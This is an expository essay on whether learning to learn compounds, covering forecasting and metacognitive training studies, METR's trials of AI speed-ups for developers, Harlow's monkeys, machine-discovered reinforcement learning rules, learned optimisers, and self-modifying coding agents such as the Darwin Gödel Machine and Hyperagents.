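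Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same 100 events, of which 70 happen. Anna says 70% every time, so her score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Ben says 95% every time and scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Both think each event will probably happen, but Ben is so overconfident that he would have done better by saying 50% every time. The difference between their scores is the square of the gap between his 95% forecast and the 70% of events that happened.

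Anna's calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Suppose she learns to say 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 50% for the rest, of which 25 happen. She is still perfectly calibrated, and her score improves to 0.17. She has gained discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. For a person judging their own answers, discrimination means being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

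Ben could fix his calibration by subtracting 25 points from every forecast, without learning anything about the events, but Anna had to find out something new to improve her discrimination. A learner choosing between methods needs discrimination, because being less confident in every method doesn't help them pick the better one.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of such training took place in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The community set up the agency partly because it had confidently and wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. From 2011 to 2015, five university teams forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits its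 success to training, to teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, to putting the best forecasters together in elite teams, and to algorithms that combined everyone's forecasts.

The project tested the training separately by randomly assigning volunteers each year to receive it or not. The volunteers then made forecasts for eight to ten months, choosing from 100 to 150 questions. The training took at most an hour and taught people to start with how often similar things had happened before. For example, to forecast whether a president would lose office that year, they would start with how often presidents in similar countries do, then adjust for the news. They also learned to average independent estimates, revise their forecasts in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases.

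Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones by 10 to 11% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 80% sure of one outcome or the other would score 0.16. To cut that by 10%, she would have to be 83% sure and still perfectly calibrated. That gain is modest, but very good for an hour of training. Trained forecasters were also ahead at both the start and the end of each tournament, so the gain lasted.

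The study had no active control group, but in the fourth year the trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and the others 4.1, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the result. A more serious weakness is that the analysis covered only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in the year. If training led weaker forecasters to give up, the trained group would look better than it was.

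The experiment also gives some evidence about compounding, which the school programmes could not. The researchers revised the training over the years, partly by watching what the best forecasters did, but its benefit did not grow. The volunteers also changed, so the years are not strictly comparable. Comparing returning forecasters with newcomers in the same group is more informative. The returning forecasters had already received a year of scores and, if they were in the trained group, a year's benefit from the training, but they were not significantly more accurate. People who choose to return are probably keener than average, which makes this result more surprising. The study could have missed a small advantage, but the ratio of each year's gain to the previous year's (q) was probably well below 1.

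Practice within a year looks more promising. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that forecasters who spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often were more accurate. But the study scored each forecast daily, so someone who promptly updated when news arrived would score better even if their judgement had not improved.

The setting made it unusually easy to find out what worked. Each question had a deadline and precise wording, so every forecast eventually got a score, and nobody could decide after the outcome was known whether "a real possibility" had meant 30% or 70%. Forecasters could see their scores and ranks. The researchers also needed the scores, because a 10% improvement is too small to notice by reading forecasts. Most decisions at work never get a score like this. For example, a manager who is 80% sure that a reorganisation will help may never learn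 whether it did.

### Confidence training in the laboratory

The forecasters improved by consulting outside facts such as base rates. Psychologists have also tried to train people's inner sense of whether they are right, which would be more useful to a learner who has no such facts.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, trained 61 people online. On each trial, people chose which of two images had brighter lines, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time. Over eight training sessions, 29 people earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, while the other 32 earned points for managing harder images. Everyone took tests before and after the training, including a memory task in which they had to recognise images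 they had seen earlier.

The people who received feedback on their confidence became better calibrated on both the brightness task and the memory task. That would be transfer of a metacognitive skill, whereas brain training had failed to produce transfer to general ability. Their discrimination also improved on the brightness task, even after controlling for their performance, but the evidence on whether this improvement carried over to memory was inconclusive.

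Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed that two other things had changed when the training began. People didn't earn points until the second session, and earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward makes people more confident whether or not they are right. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. In the first session, a rating of 1 naturally meant a 50% chance of being right, because people were choosing between two images and a pure guess is right half the time. From the second session, the points system treated a 1 as certainty of being wrong.

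| Rating | Natural meaning in the first session | Meaning under the points system | Average score for giving it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 83% | 67% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |

The last column applies the study's scoring rule, one minus the Brier score, to a person who is right 75% of the time. That person could raise their score from 0.64 to 0.81 by giving every trial a 3 instead of a 2. They would look much better calibrated without knowing any more about which of their answers were right. The same habit would raise their score on the memory task, so the apparent transfer could be only a change in how they use the scale.

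Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They simulated people who simply raised their ratings and found that this would improve calibration but lower discrimination, whereas their participants' discrimination rose. Rouy and colleagues replied that crowding ratings into the top of the scale can also raise measured discrimination, for instance because it is easier to use two ratings consistently than four.

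The timing of the rise in confidence supports Rouy and colleagues. When they reanalysed the original data, they found that confidence had jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second, before training could have had much effect. From the second session to the last, the trained group's discrimination did not improve significantly more than the control group's. They then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a confidence scale that kept the same meaning throughout. Discrimination did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. The new study had only 18 people in its final analysis and reused the original experiment's control group. This evidence casts doubt on the original result but doesn't show that such training can't work.

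A much larger experiment had a similar result. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, had 443 people judge whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os and rate their confidence. About half learned after every trial whether they had been right. In that group, people who were more accurate also tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.27), whereas the other group showed no such relation. Feedback therefore improved calibration across the group but not discrimination. The better calibration disappeared when people switched to judging, without feedback, whether a grid had more red or blue circles. In a further experiment, 3,500 trials over seven days did not improve discrimination either. The feedback concerned people's answers rather than their confidence, so this was not a direct test of Carpenter's method.

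Two other studies are more hopeful. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports that people who are good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on one kind of task tend to be good at it on others, and suggests that training might transfer. But n-back scores were also correlated with scores on pattern tests, and raising n-back scores did not raise pattern-test scores. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making*, which had 34 people in each group, reports a benefit from three sessions of training in which people reproduced the direction of moving dots. The question is still open, but there is good evidence only that feedback changes how people use a confidence scale, and little that it helps them recognize their own errors.

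### Training against particular biases

Another approach is to teach people about specific errors of judgement. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game let players make the errors and gave them personal feedback. It reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the video reduced them by at least 19% at both times.

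These are large effects for a single session, but the tests measured the same biases that the training had just explained. Someone who has learned about confirmation bias may recognise a question designed to reveal it and still show the bias at work, where nothing prompts them to check for it.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the training transferred to a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. All 290 graduate students received the training, and the timetable determined whether they did so before or after solving the case. They did not know that the two were connected. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option, which appealed mainly to people who did not look for evidence against it. Their written answers suggested that they had tested their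 first idea more critically.

This is better evidence of transfer than most brain-training studies offer, because the students had to apply the lesson unprompted to a different kind of problem. But it was a classroom exercise with a known answer, and it tested only one bias. Training might also have made students more cautious in general, which would have helped them in this case but hurt them where the bold choice was better. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2015 study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

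### Misjudging one's own speed

Someone who adopts a new way of working has to compare it with the old way, which they no longer use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software developers make this comparison. For the study, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

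The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The study had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

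They recorded how long every task took, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never found out how long it would have taken the other way. If a task took three hours with AI, they couldn't tell whether the AI had slowed them down or the task was hard. The researchers could see the difference only by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the average times.

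The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first study needed about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. The true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take AI two hours but take him 20 by hand. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

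METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem of selective tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This pilot compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

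People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up have also risen. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate display of their data. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. We can't tell whether they corrected their bias or overcorrected it. The same problem affects AI laboratory staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their research.

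### The cost of outside scoring

Even with perfect memories and no wishful thinking, the developers would have had the same problem, because they never had the information they needed. A machine that changes how it works also has to find out how its old version would have done. Its engineers can run both versions on the same task from the same starting point, but a person can't go back and repeat a task that way. The two results still have to be scored, and if the machine scores them itself, its scoring may have the same faults as its answers.

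Scoring any learner also takes more testing as its gains shrink. Suppose a system solves half of its test tasks, and its developers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the new version solves 60%, they need to test each version on about 385 tasks. For an improvement to 55% they need about 1,560, and for 52.5% about 6,270. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. If q is 0.5, each round of improvement needs about four times as much testing as the one before. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but they still grow at the same rate.

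Whether this matters depends on how quickly the scores arrive. A computer can check 6,000 short programs in an afternoon, but a forecasting tournament that settles 150 questions a year would take about 40 years to settle 6,000.

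## Learning to learn, from monkeys to machine-discovered algorithms

Most brain-training studies did not test whether people learned new tasks faster afterwards. Faster learning would matter more for recursive self-improvement than a better score on a new task, because it could help with whatever a person learns next, including better ways to learn. Experiments in the 1940s showed that training can make monkeys learn faster, at least for one kind of problem.

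### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which covered food. The same object covered the food throughout a problem, though it sometimes changed sides. After a few choices, Harlow started a new problem with two new objects. The first choice in each problem had to be a guess, so the second shows how much a monkey learned from a single result. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) says the monkeys got the second choice right 52% of the time in the first 8 problems and over 90% of the time in the last 112 of the 344 problems.

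The monkeys behaved as if they had learned a rule that psychologists call "win-stay, lose-shift", which is to choose the same object again if it had food under it and otherwise switch. The rule doesn't depend on the particular object, so it works with objects the monkey has never seen. But it works only if the food stays under the same object. If the food moved to the other object after every correct choice, a monkey following the rule would be wrong after each success. Monkeys can learn the opposite rule, but they need separate training.

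Monkeys trained on Harlow's problems transferred only part of their skill to the closely related reversal problem, in which the food moves to the other object partway through and stays there. A monkey following win-stay, lose-shift would need only one mistake to adjust, so Medin doubted that they had learned an abstract rule at all. He suggested that they had come to expect food from objects rather than from the left or right side, which helped them pay attention to the relevant cue.

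The choice of training problems also mattered. In one experiment, 2,000 trials with the same six pairs of objects did not improve monkeys' later learning, probably because they could memorise the six answers. In another, five monkeys trained with only four objects, but in every possible pairing and with each object sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so memorising didn't help. These monkeys did very well as soon as they met new objects. A later study found that training with new objects also had a benefit of its own.

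Once Harlow's monkeys chose correctly on the second trial of nearly every problem, they had little left to learn about learning from problems of this kind.

### Video games and the speed of learning

The strongest claim of this kind about people concerns action video games. *Learning and Transfer* (Bavelier and Green, 2024) argues that these games improve players' control of their attention, which lets them take in more information from a new task and so learn it faster.

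In *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"* (2021), Zhang, Chopin and colleagues tested this in two experiments. They randomly assigned people who rarely played action games to 45 hours of either shooting games, such as *Call of Duty*, or slower games, such as *The Sims 3*. Both groups then spent several days learning two new tasks. One was to judge the tilt of a faint striped pattern hidden in visual noise, and the other was the dual n-back.

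Twenty-five people completed the first experiment. Those who had played action games learned faster, with effect sizes of 0.91 for the tilt task and 1.85 for the n-back. In the second experiment, which 52 people completed, the effects were 0.83 and 1.15. These are very large by the standards of brain training, where the average far transfer from action games was about zero under proper controls. Faster learning is compatible with that near-zero average because both groups in the second experiment started the new tasks at the same level, so a single test straight after training would have shown no benefit. On the tilt task, the action players also finished at the same level as the other group, but reached it sooner.

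About a quarter of the participants dropped out of each experiment. If slow learners were more likely to give up on the shooting games, the remaining players would learn faster on average even if the games had no effect. In the second experiment, the action group also expected a bigger mental benefit than the control group did, although within each group the people with higher expectations did not learn faster.

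A harder problem is that people can learn a task for the first time only once, so Zhang and colleagues had to use a different task to measure learning before the games. They had planned to compare each person's results on the two tasks, but performance on one didn't predict performance on the other, so they instead compared the groups only after training. We therefore can't be sure that the groups would have learned at the same speed without the games. The lack of correlation also casts some doubt on whether people have a general learning speed that training could raise.

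The experiments also did not support the proposed explanation, since people with better control of attention did not learn faster. *Enhancing perceptual and attentional skills requires common demands* argues that action games help only with tasks that make similar demands. Both of the new tasks required people to respond to brief images on a screen, as shooting games do. The results are a good reason to measure learning speed more often, but they don't show that action games help people learn unrelated subjects such as chemistry, or find better ways to learn.

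### Learning in two loops

AI researchers call learning to learn "meta-learning", and usually describe it as two loops. In the inner loop, a learner improves with experience on one task. In the outer loop, a slower process changes how the learner learns, based on how well it did on many tasks. For Harlow's monkeys, the inner loop was the few choices within a problem, and the outer loop was the series of 344 problems.

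The outer loop can use calculus if the developers can trace how the learning rule affected the result. Let η be the settings of the learning rule, θ what the learner ends up with after using it, and *J* the learner's score. Then

d*J*/dη = (d*J*/dθ) × (dθ/dη)

The first factor is how much the score depends on what the learner learned, and the second is how much what it learned depends on the rule. The outer loop changes η in the direction that raises *J*, then repeats with more tasks.

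In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers at DeepMind gave a version of Harlow's task to a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next in its internal activity. Two images appeared on each trial, and the network earned a reward for looking at the right one. After training, the researchers fixed the network's weights and tested it on images it had never seen. It could still use the result of one choice to make the next. The outer loop had stored a way of learning in the weights, and the inner loop now ran entirely in the network's activity. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) notes that the network improved over time in much the same way as Harlow's monkeys.

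The new images tested whether the network could handle new objects, but every problem still had the same form. If the food moved after each success, there would be no more reason to expect a network trained only on this task to do well than a monkey with the same training.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward. An update rule determines how the agent changes after each stretch of experience, and for decades researchers designed these rules by hand. DQN's rule, for example, trains a network to predict how much future reward each action will bring. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead used an automated search to find a rule. The search used only toy environments, but agents that learned by the resulting rule could play Atari video games with some success.

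Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, published in *Nature*) then came from a search in far harder environments. Its update rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. It reads a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended, and produces targets for the agent, such as how likely each action should have been. Training then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning, so the search was free to find a use for them. Some came to indicate that a large reward was near, or how uncertain the agent's choices would soon be.

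The meta-network began with random weights, so at first it did not help the agents learn. The researchers had many agents learn from it, each in its own game, and calculated which changes to the meta-network would have led to higher scores. They first used 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. For a second rule, Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds.

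To test a rule, the researchers froze it and used it to train new agents. These agents began each game knowing nothing about it, so any transfer came from the way they learned. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), one reader's summary, collects the scores reported in the *Nature* paper. On Atari, Disco57 scored 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Disco57 beat every published hand-designed rule, but it was tested here on the same games used to discover it.

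The unfamiliar games are a better test. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, which was not used to discover it. In NetHack, a long, complicated dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition without any of the special help that entrants often build in. Disco103 was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on everything else. Among the games used to discover neither rule, Disco103 beat Disco57 in NetHack, reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to the best known result in the puzzle game Sokoban.

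Oh and colleagues conclude that rules improve as the training environments become more numerous, varied and complex. But comparing these two rules can't show how much of the gain came from variety, because the search for Disco103 also used more agents (206 instead of 128) and nearly twice as much computing time.

### Follow-up tests in 2026

An independent researcher tried to supply the variety automatically. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used DiscoRL's method with 16 games generated by neural networks with random weights. Each game had four actions, lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step. The resulting rule was better than an untrained one on every game tested. On four generated games that the search had not used, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It did much worse on six games designed by people:

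| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed by Gaspard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |

The last column shows the share of the distance from the untrained rule to DQN that was covered. It averages 43%, less than half the figure for new games from the generated family. In Acrobot, for example, an agent has to build up momentum before it sees any benefit from its actions, and games with a reward at every step offer little practice at that. But the experiment was a single run with less than 1% of the experience used to train Disco57, so more training might close some of the gap.

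The table also shows Disco103 losing to DQN on four of the six games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, which were among its training games. The difference lay in the agents. To save money, Gaspard used much smaller ones that read the game's memory instead of the screen, and trained them for 4 million steps rather than the 200 million of the original tests. They may also have needed a different learning rate. Oh and colleagues had found that their rules still worked for agents larger than those used in the search, so a rule may work for larger agents but not for much smaller ones.

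Disco103 had also only trained agents that learned alone. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train an agent alongside a teammate that was also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07, but when the trained agent was paired with its teammate as it was before training, they scored 0.12 less than the original pair. The teammate had apparently been making up for an agent that was getting worse. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard hand-designed method, including with unfamiliar partners. It also did better with unfamiliar partners in a cooking game, where agents trained by the standard method had developed fixed habits and kept colliding with their new partners. The rule could therefore be useful outside the conditions it was developed for, but its designers' results gave little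 indication of how it would behave there.

### Learned optimisers

Researchers have also tried to learn the optimiser, the part of training that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers use a hand-designed optimiser such as Adam or its variant AdamW. The most ambitious learned optimiser, VeLO, was trained on thousands of tasks using 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip). *VeLO* (2022) reports that the optimiser beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in its main test.

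VeLO did poorly on tasks unlike those it had trained on. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and very few of its training tasks had involved models even 5% of that size. On one chemistry task, it was far ahead of the usual method for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse from 200,000 steps, the longest run it had trained on. Under one form of reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot stood still instead of learning to walk. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then tested VeLO on a standard set of benchmarks and found that it needed tuning after all and was no faster than its competitors.

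Recent work suggests that such failures do not come simply from too little variety. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser for only 4.5 hours on a single graphics chip, using four tasks in which a tiny network learns to classify 8 × 8-pixel images. The optimiser was then competitive with AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything it had trained on.

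Celo2's designers made the problem easier by setting the size of each change with a formula that a person tunes, so the learned part has to find only the direction. VeLO had to learn the size too, and the right size can differ a million-fold between parts of different networks. Moudgil and colleagues also rescaled the training networks at random, which made four tasks work like many more. Without this rescaling, a test model's error rose from 3.81 to 4.42, while removing the fixed size raised it only to 3.96. Celo2 therefore made up for having few training tasks partly with human knowledge about what stays the same between small and large models, and partly with the artificial variety that rescaling added.

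Learned optimisers still seem to do worse on tasks further from those they were trained on. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) improved Celo2 by training it more on the late stages of training runs, when small errors have added up. Their version beat Muon, one of the best hand-designed optimisers, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion.

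### The range of one life

A learned way of learning therefore works on about as wide a range of problems as it was trained on, provided that the training varied in the right way. Monkeys learned a lot from four objects whose roles kept changing, but nothing general from six pairs they could memorise. Built-in knowledge can extend the range, as in Celo2, but someone has to know what to build in.

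Machines can train on far more variety than a person can. Gaspard estimates that Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form. Even if each step was one frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, that is 18 years of nonstop play, or more than a century at four hours a day. DiscoRL's agents also kept restarting from nothing under a slightly different rule, which a person can't do.

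The comparison leaves out what people are born with. Evolution was also an outer loop, and it ran for millions of years, which is probably one reason a person can pick up a new video game in minutes while DiscoRL's agents need millions of steps. But evolution is much too slow for anyone to use, and the outer loop a person runs within a lifetime has very few trials.

On this evidence, machines are no longer limited in how much they can practise, but what they learn still depends on what they practise. People chose or built all 103 of Disco103's environments, and each came with a score that the outer loop used to check whether a change had helped. To learn to do research this way, a system would need a wide range of research problems with equally clear scores, which are much harder to produce than games.

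The outer loop also stayed as its designers had written it. DiscoRL improved the rule by which agents learn, but not the method for finding such rules. Huang and colleagues used AdamW to train an optimiser that then outperformed AdamW. By using each new optimiser to train the next, they could have measured whether the gains grew or shrank.

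## Agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

Liu and van der Schaar argue that self-improving agents tend to stall when people set the improvement process and the agent cannot adjust it as it learns, as with DiscoRL.

"Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning" divides metacognitive learning into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what a learner knows about its own abilities, the task and the available ways of learning. Planning means choosing what to learn next and how. Evaluation means checking whether the plan worked and using the result to plan better. The paper's example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but little agility, plans drills that go from basic to complex, and tracks how many of her passes succeed so she can tell when she needs a coach.

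A fixed improvement process can fail because the task changes. For example, a loop that trains a model on its own correct solutions does little to help a robot learn fine motor skills. A fixed process can also fail because the agent outgrows it, as an athlete outgrows simple corrections.

Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and chooses its own next task, and did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But the way it learned each skill stayed fixed, and one game is little evidence for a general claim. Liu and van der Schaar accept that their hypothesis needs systematic tests.

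### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that improves its own improvement procedure is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help it reach its goal. According to *Goedel Machines*, this rule would also stop the machine from swapping its goal for an easier one, because it would first have to prove that the swap would serve its current goal.

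Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. A new search tool, for example, might help or hinder a coding agent, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing. It started with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.

Each round begins with an archive of every working agent so far. A selection rule picks one as a parent, favoring agents with higher test scores and fewer children but giving every agent some chance. A language model then reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and writes a request for one general improvement, such as a better editing tool. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and goes on to more if it does well. If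 it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs.

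Progress was slower when the original agent made all the edits, so the improved agents must have been better at editing than the original. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement. Progress was also slower without the archive, when each agent replaced its parent. An edit that lowers the score may make a better one possible later, and the archive keeps the edited agent available.

The system gets better at improving itself because editing its own code is a coding task. If it practised writing poetry instead, there would be no reason to expect better edits. Even in coding, the researchers' instructions for turning failures into requests, an important part of the process, never changed.

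### Making the editor editable

A second agent could improve those instructions, but its own instructions would then be fixed, and adding a third agent would only move the problem again. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead combines two agents in a single program, called a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, or editor, can change any part of the program, including itself. The editor's only initial instruction was to modify any part of the code, and it could see earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

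The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once. One was to read an AI research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The other was to write the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. In training the robot had to walk forward, while in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table shows the median test scores of five runs, each lasting 100 rounds:

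| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed at both tasks, as one would expect if its recursion works only for coding. It did much better after people rewrote its instructions for the new tasks. Hyperagents scored higher still without this help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting the agent edit its own improvement procedure therefore saved people some work, but there is no clear evidence that it produced better results than their rewritten instructions.

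### The transfer test

An editor that has learned how to improve agents in general should also be useful on a task it has never seen. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave one hyperagent from each of the five runs a new task, grading proposed solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each grade is 0, 1, 6 or 7, and an agent's score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

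They froze each editor, so that it could change the task code but not itself, and gave it 50 rounds. They measured the gain as the test score of the best new agent minus that of the agent it started from. They also repeated the test with only the editor's code transferred, with only the task code transferred, and with neither:

| Code transferred | Gain in each run | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
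| Task code only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Editor only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

All ten runs with a transferred editor gained at least 0.54, while nine of the ten with the original editor gained 0.19 or less, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta-level code. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions gained almost nothing on the new task, although they had also practised on papers and robots.

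Practice at one set of tasks made the system better at improving itself on another, which human training studies have rarely found. The researchers could also remove each part of the code to see which one was responsible. Nobody can isolate a student's study habits and transfer them to someone who knows none of the subject.

### The habits the agents acquired

The transferred editors had written several tools for themselves. One was a performance tracker, which saved each agent's score with its task and the time. It also calculated a trend by taking the average of the latest five scores and subtracting the average of the five before them.

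Another was a memory file, in which the editor recorded explanations and plans as well as scores. In one run, the agent from round 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only 25% of them. The agent from round 64 was more balanced and had 61% accuracy. By round 66, accuracy had fallen to 52% because the agent accepted 94% of papers. In its notes, the editor attributed the agent's leniency to phrases such as "critical yet fair" and proposed combining the strictness of round 55 with the balance of round 64.

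Editors also learned to account for how many rounds remained. One wrote instructions to attempt fundamental changes when more than five rounds were left and to make only cautious changes at the end. Another added a check for agents that gave nearly every paper the same verdict. The check detected an agent that was accepting 99% of papers, and accuracy later rose from 49% to 63%.

These habits resemble the cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluating that schools teach. Telling the model to be a "rigorous" reviewer proved unreliable, but giving it a checklist of weaknesses to look for before reaching a verdict helped. A student will probably also get more from a list of things to check than from advice to be careful.

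There are two important differences. First, nobody asked the agents for a tracker or a memory, although the language model behind the editor had almost certainly been trained on many programs that keep logs, so it probably reproduced these ideas rather than inventing them. Second, an agent's habits are written into its code, so a tracker can record the score every round, whereas many teachers in the Let's Think trial ran out of time for reflection.

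However, keeping records doesn't improve the evidence. With 100 papers, an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between rounds 55 and 64 could easily be chance. The editor analysed it anyway, then set a target of 62 to 64%, a narrower range than the test could reliably measure. The agent that accepted 94% of papers was a much clearer case. An editor with a good memory can store false lessons along with true ones, and later editors will build on both.

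### A faster start or a higher ceiling

The gain of 0.630 overstates how much the agent's grading improved, because the starting score of 0.0 came from a formatting failure. The first agent did not give its grades in the required format, so the scoring program counted every grade as wrong, regardless of whether it was correct. An agent that chose among the four grades at random, in the right format, would match the experts about 25% of the time.

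The paper-review task had started with the same failure. An editor that had learned to notice from the results that no answers were getting through, and to repair the output, would have had the skill it needed for the mathematics task. This transfer is still useful, because the original editor usually failed to make the repair in 50 rounds. But it fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements, and it is weaker evidence of a general ability to improve agents. The tasks also share other elements, since both involve judging a long document and choosing from a short list of verdicts.

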